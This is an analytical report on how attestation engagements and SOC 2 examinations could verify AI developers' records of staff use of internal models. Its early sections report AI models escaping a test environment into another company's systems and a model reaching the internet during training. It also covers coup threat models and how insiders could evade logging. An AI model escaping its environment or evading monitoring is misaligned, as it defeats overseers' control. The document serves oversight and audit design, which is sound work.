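# Attestation engagements to verify AI developers' records of how staff use their own models

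## Attestation engagements and records of staff use of AI models

In an attestation engagement, an independent accountant reports whether something for which another party is responsible meets stated criteria. Accountants do this for many nonfinancial subjects. The Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) gives examples such as product performance figures, a care home's compliance with Medicaid rules and the security of computer systems. In the United States, accountants follow attestation standards that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues, separate from its standards for auditing financial statements.

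Attestation engagements could have a new use at companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use their employers' models every day, often before anyone outside can. A developer could keep usage records showing who used which model, when and by what route, what the person asked and what the model returned. An accountant could then examine whether the records are complete, whether the developer keeps them and whether anyone reads them.

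### Why a developer's own staff are a separate risk

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers' staff use new models for weeks or months before any public release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, in internal use from February 24, 2026. It announced the model on April 7 and released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. In the six weeks before the announcement, only insiders or people who broke in could have used the model to attack other networks.

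The internal version may also have fewer restraints. Researchers need "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, to find out the worst a model can do. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use these models in research and development more generally. Unlike a public chatbot, an internal research system might also be able to run code on the developer's servers and alter its production systems, and an employee with the right permissions could redirect it toward a harmful goal.

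In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had cheated on a test of hacking skill by breaking out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of them was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. It is harder to establish how often staff work with such versions. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reported on October 2 that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, believe developers have many times failed to deploy internal safeguards, but this is testimony with no count to support it.

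Delaney and colleagues distinguish two dangers. A model may misbehave on its own initiative, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) to an outside server. Or an employee or contractor may misuse, steal or tamper with a well-behaved model. To address the insider risk, they want developers to report how they vet staff, how many people hold each level of access, how many can reach versions with reduced safety filters, and whether the company logs all interactions. They want this information to go to regulators in confidence, since publishing a company's defenses would help future insiders. They acknowledge that such reporting goes beyond current industry practice.

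*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes an insider crime larger than theft or sabotage, the use of AI to seize power. The research organization Forethought published the paper in April 2025. According to the paper, would-be rulers in the past needed the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems able to do the same work would remove that check. Leaders might staff an army or a bureaucracy with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone might build a hidden loyalty into a model that others then rely on. Or a small group might keep to itself a model that excels at weapons design, hacking or strategy, and so secretly gain the equivalent of a large expert staff.

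Usage records matter most when access is exclusive in this way. The people with such access work at the developer or close to it, and senior executives are among the best placed to get it. A plot would require a great deal of work by the model, and each request would normally pass through the developer's systems. If those systems record every request, and someone outside the chain of command can check the record, the plotters can no longer count on secrecy. Davidson and his co-authors want rules against such use, and they want developers to tell outsiders what their models can do and how their computing power is used. Having an outsider check the log is one way to learn whether anyone broke the rules. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite the same worry about power concentrating among insiders, and they ask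 developers to disclose roughly how many employees have access and how senior they are.

The main doubt about these records is that the people best placed to misuse a model in this way can also order a change to the logging, grant an exemption, or have someone set up an unlogged copy of the model. Today executives would usually have to ask engineers to do such things, and any of those engineers might refuse or report it. That safeguard weakens as models take over the engineering. Transformer noted Anthropic's statement in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, and an executive with administrator rights and a helpful-only agent might one day need no one else's help. The coup scenario is also a forecast based on history and expected capabilities, with no known case at an AI developer. Most insiders, such as contractors and mid-level employees, cannot alter the logging system,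 and records are more effective against them.

### What developers have published about recording and monitoring

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., April 2025) stated that no governance of internal deployment existed. Developers have since published a fair amount on the subject, but most of it is about monitoring models and very little is about monitoring the staff who use them.

OpenAI has given the most detail about its agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Charnock and colleagues report that earlier in 2026 it described how it monitors internal coding agents for signs of misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intended, and what its Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams do. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that by October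 30, 2026 OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of its coding agent Codex. Probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read a full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through the new system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the recording. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an attack it already understood, so a live case from September is somewhat better evidence. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the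 alert three minutes later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 18, 2026, again lists close monitoring of model behavior among the measures for internal deployment.

This monitoring is meant to detect models doing something their developer did not intend, so it may well miss a session in which the model does exactly what a malicious employee asked. Monitoring of staff use could draw on some of the same data, though. When an employee starts a Codex session, the full transcript already records what they asked and how the model responded. To turn it into a usage record, the developer would need to attach the employee's name, keep the transcript for a known period, and do the same for chat tools and for people who run the weights directly.

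AI developers have published little about staff use of their models. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), in which the company wrote that its safeguards must withstand malicious actors inside as well as outside the company. They also quote Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025), which includes illustrative measures for high-stakes internal deployments. Those measures address a model that might undermine human control, so they concern the monitoring of AI agents rather than staff.

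Anthropic has come closest to a commitment on records of what people do. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals from February 2026, includes preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself". According to Blockchain News, a trade site and a weak source, the goals also include comprehensive records of all critical AI development activities, which AI would analyze for insider threats. Records of "development activities" might leave out an executive who uses a model for some other purpose, and a goal is little evidence of what already works. Goals on the roadmap also change. Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals*, includes one on attacking its own safeguards that the company set on February 19, 2026, completed on October 6 and removed from the roadmap on October 19.

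Anthropic acknowledged limits to its defenses in the same month that it set those goals. Its February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of ASL-3, the security standard the company was applying, because defending against them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

Almost all of these are companies' statements about themselves. Charnock and colleagues concede that, under their own proposals, an outsider without access to the internal models and surrounding infrastructure can hardly confirm a report beyond what the developer chooses to disclose. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could hold a published statement against a company if it later turned out to be false. But regulators can do that only if someone can show the statement is false, and the evidence for usage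 records is on the developer's own servers.

### The parties to an attestation and the steps to an opinion

In an attestation engagement, an outsider examines that kind of proof. The engagement involves three parties. The responsible party answers for the subject matter being examined. The auditor, whom the US attestation standards call the "practitioner", is independent of the responsible party and reports on the subject matter. The intended users rely on the report, usually because they cannot check the subject matter themselves.

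The Journal of Accountancy article gives the example of an invented day-care center run by Jane Key, whose accountant is Sara Jones. Regulations require two carers for every ten children up to age three, and Key advertises a better ratio of three for every eight. Customers and regulators begin to ask for a report on whether the advertising is accurate.

Key's company is the responsible party, Jones is the auditor, and the customers and regulators are the intended users. One part of the subject matter is the staffing of the rooms. The criteria are the benchmarks Jones judges it against, and the choice of criteria can change the conclusion. For 40 small children, the regulations require eight carers and Key has promised fifteen, so a morning with ten carers meets the regulations but falls five short of Key's promise.

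Key's management then makes an assertion, a written statement that the center met the criteria. Jones considers where error or fraud could make that statement wrong and gathers evidence to check those points. She might compare sign-in sheets with the payroll or visit unannounced. She then gives an opinion on whether the staffing met the criteria in all material respects, meaning with no lapses large enough to matter to the people relying on her. This kind of engagement, called an examination, gives reasonable assurance, which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. Less extensive engagements give less assurance.

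In the article, Key's management has no reasonable basis for an assertion, so Jones cannot perform the examination, and the center settles for a lesser service while it plans better procedures. The article states that the prospect of an auditor's report does not replace the responsible party's own grounds for its assertion, and that in some cases those grounds may require a formal process with extensive internal control.

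An AI developer would be in Key's position. The subject matter would be its usage records and the controls over them, and the intended users might be its board, a regulator, its customers or the public. Suppose the criteria required that the record include every use of a frontier model by staff, by executives or by agents they start, that the record be kept for a fixed period, and that someone other than the user review it. Management would have to assert in writing that it met these criteria. To have grounds for the assertion, it would need an inventory of every access path, meaning every route by which a person or program can get output from a model. Without that inventory, the company would be no more ready for an examination than the day-care center was. The developer's auditor would also have a harder job than Jones, who can count the children in a room, because the auditor could not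 find unlogged uses by examining the log.

### Certification, internal audit and model evaluation

Certification is the practice most similar to attestation. A certification body checks whether an organization conforms to a published standard and, if it does, issues a certificate. The main standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A certificate covers a company's system for managing AI, whereas an attestation opinion can address one narrow claim, such as the completeness of a log. Internal audit may involve much the same testing as an attestation, but internal auditors work for the developer and report to its management or board.

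Model evaluation, unlike attestation of staff-use records, examines what a model can do and tends to do. The agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16, 2026 with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, illustrate this difference. Depending on the evaluation, OpenAI will give them model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and some of them will work as embedded evaluators inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out four claims that Apollo will assess, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo could find all four true even if an executive had worked with an obedient model for months and nobody had logged that use.

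Apollo's terms also use the word "attestation", but for OpenAI confirming what Apollo heard, rather than for an outsider reporting on a company's claims. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Evaluators have skills that would help auditors of usage records. Testing whether someone can evade logging calls for those skills at least as much as an accountant's. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organization METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since published the first assessment of internal-deployment risk across companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models.

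No AI developer appears to have published an examination of its internal usage records, judging by a late 2026 search of news coverage and research preprints. The search did not cover SOC 2 reports, in which accountants give an opinion on a service organization's controls. Companies usually show these reports only to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so a developer's report may cover staff use of its models without the public knowing.

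## Choosing the type of engagement

A developer that wants an accountant to report on its usage records must decide which service to buy and whether the accountant should report on the records or on the controls that produce them. Both decisions limit what a reader can conclude from the report.

The AICPA's attestation standards set out the services in numbered sections labelled AT-C. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026) describes these sections as building blocks in three layers. AT-C 105 applies to every attestation engagement. The 200 series covers the kinds of service: assertion-based examination (205), direct examination (206), review (210) and agreed-upon procedures (215). The 300 series adds requirements for particular subjects, such as compliance with laws and contracts (315). An accountant who examines whether a company complied with a contract therefore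 works under sections 105, 205 and 315.

| Engagement | Who measures the subject matter against the criteria | Assertion needed? | Assurance | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based examination (AT-C 205) | The developer, whose work the auditor then tests | Yes | Reasonable | Opinion |
| Direct examination (AT-C 206) | The auditor | No | Reasonable | Opinion |
| Review (AT-C 210) | The developer, whose work the auditor checks less fully | Yes | Limited | Conclusion on whether the auditor knows of any material change the subject matter needs |
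| Agreed-upon procedures (AT-C 215) | Nobody; the auditor carries out a list of procedures | No | None | Findings, procedure by procedure |
| Compliance examination (AT-C 315 with 205) | The developer, whose work the auditor then tests | Yes | Reasonable | Opinion on compliance |

### How each engagement fits usage records

Jane Key's day-care center could not get an assertion-based examination. This type of engagement would give readers management's signed assertion as well as the auditor's opinion. Before anyone at a developer could responsibly sign the assertion, the company would need to check the log regularly against its inventory of access paths.

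In a direct examination, which the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board introduced in 2020, the auditor does the measuring and management gives no assertion. This could appeal to a board that wants an opinion before management is ready to make an assertion. But somebody still has to find every route to the models, and an auditor new to the company may well miss routes that its engineers know about. If the auditor cannot gather enough evidence, the developer will have paid for an examination and learned only that it lacked an inventory of those routes. Readers also get no public assertion, although management still signs a letter of representations to the auditor, as in every attestation engagement.

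An accountant also cannot use AT-C 206 where a 300-series section applies, and so cannot report on compliance with regulations through a direct examination. If a statute or government contract required a developer to log staff use, the engagement would fall under AT-C 315, and management would have to make an assertion. If the developer adopted the criteria voluntarily, the accountant could normally perform either an assertion-based or a direct examination.

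Agreed-upon procedures require much less of the developer. The auditor and the client agree on a list of procedures, and the auditor carries them out and reports the results. For usage records, the auditor might start 200 test sessions through the access paths on the developer's list and report that 197 of them appeared in the log. The auditor would offer no view on whether the three missing sessions matter, so the reader would have to judge.

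Key's center bought agreed-upon procedures in both years of the Journal of Accountancy example. In the first year the report was for management alone. In the second, Key wanted a report to show to customers and regulators, and Jones explained that they could read a general-use report without having agreed to the procedures, provided Key had accepted them as appropriate. This freedom is a weakness when the client is an AI developer, because the company could publish accurate findings from procedures that left out executives' accounts, and only an attentive reader would notice. Agreed-upon procedures are still probably the best value of the five types as private preparation for an examination.

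In a review, the auditor seeks only limited assurance. Deloitte's *AICPA Issues Revised Statement on Review Engagements* (2020) describes the objective as learning whether the subject matter needs any "material modifications" to meet the criteria. The auditor mostly asks questions and performs analytical procedures, which look for inconsistent figures. With a usage log, that might involve asking the security team how logging works and comparing weekly sessions with the number of staff who have access. This would reveal a week with no entries but not a handful of missing sessions by one executive. The AICPA's 2020 revision requires the report to summarize the work behind the conclusion (AICPA, 2020), so readers can see how far the auditor went.

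### Whether a review may cover controls

US standards probably do not allow a developer to buy a review of its logging controls as a cheaper substitute for an examination. The clearest wording comes from older attestation standards held by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed US companies. Its *AT Section 501*, on internal control, tells the accountant not to "accept an engagement to review such subject matter". Another PCAOB text, on compliance, rules out reviews of a company's compliance with specified requirements and of its internal control over compliance. A neighboring paragraph allows an accountant to examine those controls if suitable criteria exist.

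The rule probably exists because questions and analytical procedures work best on numbers, and a control such as "a manager approves each exemption" produces few numbers.

Those texts predate the current AT-C 210, and later evidence is mixed on whether the rule still applies. Published summaries of the 2020 revision mention no change to it. Yet in the 2022 day-care article, Jones offers Key a review of whether its policies follow the regulations, which the older wording would have forbidden. The article also says that accountants should check whether the standards prohibit a review of their subject. A developer that wants a review should therefore assume that it can cover only the records, and should have its auditor confirm this in AT-C 210 before they agree on terms.

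### An opinion on the records or on the controls

An opinion on the records would address a claim such as "every use of a frontier model by staff between January and June is in the log", while an opinion on the controls would address one such as "the logging controls operated effectively between January and June". The standards have long allowed both. The AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016), which the AT-C series has since replaced, lists both historical events and systems and processes such as internal control as possible subject matter, either at a point in time or over a period.

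A developer's logging controls can operate effectively even when its claim that every use is in the log is false. Suppose that a developer sends all requests from its chat tool, coding agent and API through one gateway, which writes the log. Staff can switch off logging for an account only with a vice president's written approval. The auditor tests the gateway and the approvals for six months and finds that both worked as the company described. During those months, a vice president approved an exemption for the chief executive, who then held 300 unrecorded sessions. The log would also be incomplete, with no failure in the tested controls, if a researcher loaded the weights onto a cluster that the gateway did not serve and the company's description of its controls left out that route.

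Suppose that another developer has no approval rule for turning off logging. Any of five administrators can do it, and the system sends an alert to a mailbox that nobody reads. Between January and June, none of them changes the setting and the gateway does not fail. The log therefore records every use in that period, but only by luck, and nothing protects it from July onward. An opinion that the log is complete for January to June would be correct, but an auditor asked about the controls would have to report that they were ineffective.

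An opinion on the records comes closer to what most readers want to know, which is whether any use went unlogged. It is also much harder to support, because the auditor has to compare the log with some separate trace of model use and will miss any use that appears in neither. Controls are easier to test, because the auditor can sample approvals or alerts and check what staff did with each. Controls are also the only sensible subject for the part of the claim about review, because review is something people do, whereas logging and retention leave a body of records to inspect.

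Carefully drafted criteria can narrow the gap between an opinion on controls and an opinion on the records. If the criteria require controls over every access path and forbid exemptions, the chief executive's 300 sessions and the researcher's cluster both count as control failures. A developer could also make a two-part assertion and have the auditor examine both parts. The first engagement should probably cover the controls, because an auditor who cannot rely on the logging controls will have trouble supporting any opinion on whether the records are complete. An opinion on the records could follow once the inventory of access paths had proved reliable for a full period. A developer could get the opinion on controls by adding usage-record criteria to its SOC 2 report.

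### ISAE 3000 for developers and readers outside the United States

Outside the United States, the usual framework is the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised), or ISAE 3000, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information and uses the same two levels, reasonable and limited assurance. Either the company or the auditor can measure the subject matter, a distinction much like the US one between assertion-based and direct examinations. Agreed-upon procedures fall under a separate international standard because they give no assurance.

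The reasons to choose ISAE 3000 are mostly practical. Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral AI in Paris, where auditors routinely use the international standards. European regulators and customers are also more likely to be familiar with ISAE 3000 than with AT-C 205. ISAE 3000 allows assurance providers from outside the accountancy profession if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control, which could make it easier for a specialist in AI security to lead the work.

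Switching between the AICPA standards and ISAE 3000 would change little of the engagement's substance. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) lists alignment with ISAE 3000, where appropriate, among the aims of the AICPA's current revisions. A US developer with many foreign readers could ask its auditor to satisfy both frameworks in one engagement and name both in the report. For a developer whose readers are mainly US regulators and customers, the AICPA standards are the simpler choice.

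### The revisions proposed in 2026

The AICPA's board is rewriting the rules that would govern such an engagement. On February 26, 2026, it published a draft revising AT-C 105, 205 and 210 and adding two sections on sustainability reports. A second draft, published on March 25, made matching changes to other sections, including 206, 215 and 315. Much of the demand comes from sustainability reporting. Of the S&P 500 companies that reported sustainability information in 2023, 73% obtained outside assurance over at least part of it, according to Center for Audit Quality figures cited in the Journal of Accountancy. But the changes to examinations apply to any subject, and several would directly affect examinations of usage records.

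The draft brings the evidence rules for examinations closer to those for financial statement audits. An auditor would have to consider whether information from the developer is precise and detailed enough, and obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete. For example, if a developer provided a list of all staff accounts with model access, the auditor would have to check the list before relying on it. The draft review standard omits this requirement, which is a serious drawback here because a reviewer could accept an incomplete list and find no problems in the logs of the accounts on it.

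The draft also covers reliance on specialists whom management employs and, in examinations, information that someone else has already reported on. Many developers run models on cloud companies' servers, so an auditor of usage records might well need to use a report on the cloud company's controls.

Risk assessment would become more detailed, with stronger requirements on fraud and suspected fraud. For many subjects, the auditor would separately consider the risk of error in characteristics such as existence, completeness, accuracy and classification. For a usage log, this means considering whether each recorded session took place, whether any are missing, and whether each entry names the right person and model. Where the subject is the effectiveness of a control, the auditor would instead assess risk against the control's objective. Fraud matters more for usage records than for many other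 subjects because a person who has misused a model has a reason to delete the entry. Auditors already assess misstatement from both fraud and error under current standards, so a developer can ask for this without waiting for the new text.

The US Government Accountability Office, which writes the auditing standards for government bodies, commented on June 30. It supported the draft's approach to evidence in examinations and agreed that the draft properly matched reasonable assurance to that of a financial statement audit. But GAO (2026) warned that the evidence wording for reviews is so close to that for examinations that accountants may end up doing the same work for both. If a review does not give enough assurance, GAO argued, the right response is to perform an examination. This advice is also sound for usage records, because an enlarged review would cost more and still give readers only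 limited assurance.

The new rules would apply to engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2029. In its question to commenters, the board assumed it would issue a final standard by June 30, 2027. Comments closed on June 30, 2026, and the AICPA's *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026), dated July 20, lists 23 responses. The board appears not to have issued a final text since. An engagement in 2027 or 2028 would therefore follow the present standards unless the auditor adopted a finished revision early. The proposal allows early adoption of the 200 series if the auditor also adopts the revised AT-C 105.

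### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how long the auditor stays, how much the auditor can see and how far the auditor trusts the company.

An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and covers one AI system, and the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence, such as log samples, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff in several departments. An AAL-3 audit takes years, and the auditor may examine any system or decision. At AAL-4, several independent teams verify continuously, using tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections to catch active deception. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term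 goal for the most advanced developers.

The paper labels AAL-1 "limited assurance", and it is fairly close to an accountant's review because both rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor. But a review could address staff use directly, whereas an AAL-1 audit provides little confidence about internal deployments. The paper does not assign accountants' reasonable assurance to any one level. An examination most resembles AAL-2 in how the auditor gathers evidence, but reasonable assurance describes the auditor's confidence in one stated claim, while an AAL describes how well the auditor knows a whole company. An accountant could reach reasonable assurance that a single gateway logged every request and know nothing about an unlogged research model. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake "portfolio blindness", where the audit is right about the system it examined but misleading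 about the company.

The AAL scale is more explicit than the accountants' vocabulary about how much deliberate concealment an audit can detect. An AAL-2 auditor can find negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but not sophisticated fraud, long-running concealment or "shadow" systems. An AAL-3 auditor would catch most concealment and any large hidden training run, provided the company accounted properly for its computing power. Only the list of things AAL-4 could detect includes relatively small hidden inference jobs (running a finished model to get output), such as an executive's secret sessions on an unlogged copy of a model.

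In January 2026, the researchers thought AAL-4 was infeasible and would be possible by late 2027 only with significant investment soon. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, around $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. These figures are for audits that cover much more than usage records, so they are a poor guide to the price of an examination limited to logging. Still, they suggest that a developer could not buy protection against determined insiders for the price of an ordinary attestation report.

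### Matching the engagement to the situation

| Situation | Suitable engagement | Subject matter | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has no reliable inventory of access paths and wants to find the gaps | Agreed-upon procedures (AT-C 215) | Specific tests of the log | No opinion, and the client helps choose the tests |
| It has an inventory, its controls have run for a full period, and outsiders want to rely on the result | Assertion-based examination (AT-C 205) | Controls first, then the records as well | Depends on criteria that cover every access path and exemption |
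| The board wants an opinion, but management has no grounds for an assertion | Direct examination (AT-C 206) | Controls or records | The auditor must build the inventory and may not find enough evidence |
| A law or contract requires the developer to log staff use | Compliance examination (AT-C 315 with 205) | Compliance with that requirement | Management must make an assertion, and a direct examination is unavailable |
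| The developer accepts lower assurance for less work | Review (AT-C 210) | Records only | Unlikely to reveal a few missing sessions |
| Most readers are outside the United States | ISAE 3000 with reasonable assurance, alone or together with AT-C 205 | Controls, records or both | US readers may know it less well |
| Readers mainly fear that senior insiders will hide their use | Examination together with AAL-3 or AAL-4 methods, such as accounting for all computing power | Records, compared with computing use | Costly, and the strongest methods are not ready |

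## Adding usage-record criteria to a SOC 2 report

AI developers that sell to businesses usually have an accountant examine their controls every year for a SOC 2 report. Adding usage records to that examination could save a good deal of work, because the auditor already knows the company's systems and tests some of the controls that a usage log depends on, such as removing departing employees' accounts. But a SOC 2 report covers a service provided to customers, and a developer's staff can use models that no customer has used.

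### How a SOC 2 examination works

Management starts by describing the system it uses to provide a service, including the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data. The description also lists the main service commitments, which are promises made to customers in contracts or published policies. An AI developer might describe the servers and staff behind its API and list a promise to keep customers' prompts confidential.

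Management then matches its controls to the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023). Every SOC 2 report covers security, through common criteria numbered CC1 to CC9, and the company chooses whether to add the other four categories. Under the criterion on granting and removing access, a company might list the control "IT closes a departing employee's accounts within one working day". For a Type 2 report, which covers a period, the auditor would sample people who left during that period and compare each person's last day with the time IT closed their accounts. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would consider only whether the control was suitably designed and in place on a given date.

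The report contains the auditor's opinion, management's assertion, the description of the system and, usually in Section 4, a table of the controls with the auditor's tests and results. The table shows readers individual deviations, such as two accounts that stayed open for a week, even when the opinion is favorable. The opinion covers the description, the design of the controls and, in a Type 2 report, whether the controls operated effectively.

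The effectiveness of controls depends on the company's objectives. According to the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), suitable controls give reasonable assurance that an entity will achieve them. In a SOC 2 examination, the objectives are the company's service commitments and the system requirements that follow from them. If a developer has promised nothing about how its own staff use models, the auditor has no objective to test on that point. The developer could bring some staff use into an ordinary SOC 2 report by making such a promise, for example that staff cannot read customers' conversations without approval. But a promise about the service it sells to customers would hardly extend to research models.

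The AICPA also publishes "points of focus" under each criterion, features that controls might have. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls need not address every point, and the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. Two developers with very different logs could therefore both meet the same criterion.

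### Access, detection and control monitoring

The CC6 criteria concern logical access, or who can get into systems and data. The company must authorize people before giving them credentials, limit their access to what their role needs, remove access they no longer need and restrict the movement of information out of the system. If the described system holds model weights, an auditor could use these criteria to check who may copy them. But CC6 does not require a record of what an authorized person does with a model, so every CC6 control can work while an approved researcher's sessions with a helpful-only model go unrecorded.

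Under CC7, a company looks for configuration changes that create weaknesses, monitors its systems for anomalies that may point to malicious acts, disasters or errors, and responds to security incidents. Companies normally rely on logs of logins, administrators' actions and network traffic for this. A developer with good CC7 controls would probably notice an employee copying a terabyte of weights at night, and it might get an alert when someone turned off the logging of model requests. But it might well miss an employee who asks a model for help with a cyberattack from a normal account, at a normal hour, through an approved tool, because its security logs need not contain prompts and answers.

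CC7 also sets no fixed period for keeping logs. A company that adds the security rule of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, to its SOC 2 report must keep data for at least six years, according to the accounting firm Crowe.

CC4 requires management to evaluate whether the company's controls exist and work, and to report weaknesses to the people who can fix them, including senior management and the board where appropriate. *How to Incorporate AI Controls into Your SOC 2 Examination* (2024), by the audit firm Schellman, applies CC4 more broadly. Among the AI controls that a company could include under CC4, it lists monitoring an AI system for its intended use and correcting unintended use or abuse. This is as close as the common criteria come to a review of staff use, but it is one firm's suggestion, and an auditor would have little basis for failing a company that had no such control. More often,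 CC4 would apply indirectly. If the security team had to review staff sessions every month, CC4 would require someone to check that the reviews took place.

Other common criteria offer some protection against people who control the logging. The AICPA revised its points of focus in 2022, and Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* emphasizes that nobody should approve or test their own changes to a system. That rule would make it harder for a single engineer to switch off a log unnoticed. The revision also calls for a hardware inventory and data-flow diagrams, which would help a developer list its access paths. Openlane's *SOC2 Framework Details* summarizes CC1.2 as requiring a board that is independent of management, so an auditor could ask whether the board is told about executives' exemptions from logging, but is unlikely to ask unless the company has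 listed a control over exemptions.

### The boundary around customer services

The main obstacle is the purpose of SOC 2. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, SOC examinations evaluate controls over customer data at service organizations such as cloud providers and payroll processors, and give assurance to those organizations' customers. Eric Ratcliffe of the audit firm 360 Advanced described a similar scope on Jackson Lewis' *We Get Privacy* podcast, namely vendors that handle customer data.

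Management sets the boundaries of the system that a SOC 2 report describes. It can leave out an unreleased model or a cluster where researchers test unfinished models without breaking any rule, though an auditor would object if it left out a server that handles customers' prompts. For example, Anthropic could have left Claude Mythos Preview out of a description of its customer services during the six weeks before it announced the model, and the description could still have been fair.

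Some internal use falls inside the boundary. Staff may use the same chat product as customers, with the same logging, or the research cluster may rely on the same login system as the public API. In these cases, a SOC 2 report gives readers some evidence about internal use. But staff with early models, helpful-only versions or direct access to the weights are the least likely to work inside the described system.

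The Trust Services Criteria apply more widely than SOC 2. The AICPA allows their use across an entire entity or at a single subsidiary or division. In a comment letter on the proposed version of the current criteria, PwC noted the drafters' view that companies could apply them to many subjects. PwC also warned that people might confuse a cybersecurity engagement with a SOC 2 examination.

The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, and Confidentiality* reprints some of the SOC 2 criteria for use in a cybersecurity risk management examination, which looks at how an organization manages cyber risk and can cover the whole organization. A developer could choose this examination to bring its research systems and its products under one opinion. The examination would still need extra criteria on usage records, because the reprinted criteria don't require a log of prompts in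 either type of engagement.

### Additional criteria and additional subject matter

Accountants call a widened SOC 2 examination a SOC 2+. A developer can widen the examination in two ways, and the choice affects every part of the report. It can keep the same described system and have the auditor judge that system's controls against additional criteria, such as a rule that every staff session produces a usage record. Or it can add subject matter that a SOC 2 examination would not otherwise cover, along with criteria for judging it.

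| Part of the report | Additional criteria | Additional subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The same system, with the logging controls and new criteria added | A separate description of internal use, with its own boundary |
| Assertion | Management extends its statement about the controls to the new criteria | Management makes a further statement about internal use |
| Tests | More controls and results in Section 4 | A separate set of tests, which can include tests of the records themselves |
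| Opinion | Also covers whether the controls met the new criteria | Includes a separate opinion on internal use |

Additional criteria cost less and are more familiar to auditors, but they apply only to the system that management has described. Additional subject matter can cover the research cluster and include the records themselves as well as the controls over them.

### An example with internal model use

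Suppose a developer has a Type 2 SOC 2 report on its API and chat product for January to June. Its employees reach its models in four ways. Most use staff accounts on the public chat product and a coding agent that calls the public API. Researchers also query unreleased models on a separate cluster, and 40 of them can load the weights directly. The company wants to show that it records each use under the user's name, keeps the record for two years and has someone outside the user's team review a sample every month.

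If the company chose additional criteria, it would turn these three aims into criteria and list its controls under each. It would also add a few paragraphs on staff accounts and the coding agent to its description. The auditor might start test sessions from several staff accounts and look for the entries, watch an administrator try to delete an old entry, and read the reviewers' notes for three of the six months. If nobody had carried out the April review, the auditor would report the deviation in Section 4 and decide whether it was serious enough to qualify the opinion, which means stating an exception to it.

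Customers would learn something useful about staff who work through the company's products, but nothing about the research cluster or the 40 people with access to the weights. Many would assume that "staff use" included both, so the company should state in the description which access paths it has left out.

If it chose additional subject matter, the company would describe internal use separately, including all four access paths. Management would assert that its controls over all four met the same three criteria. The auditor would repeat the tests above and extend them to the cluster, perhaps by comparing the storage system's record of who read the weights with the usage log. If the comparison showed that six researchers had loaded weights with scripts that bypassed the logging, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion on internal use or conclude that the controls did not meet the criteria.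 The opinion on the customer service could remain favorable.

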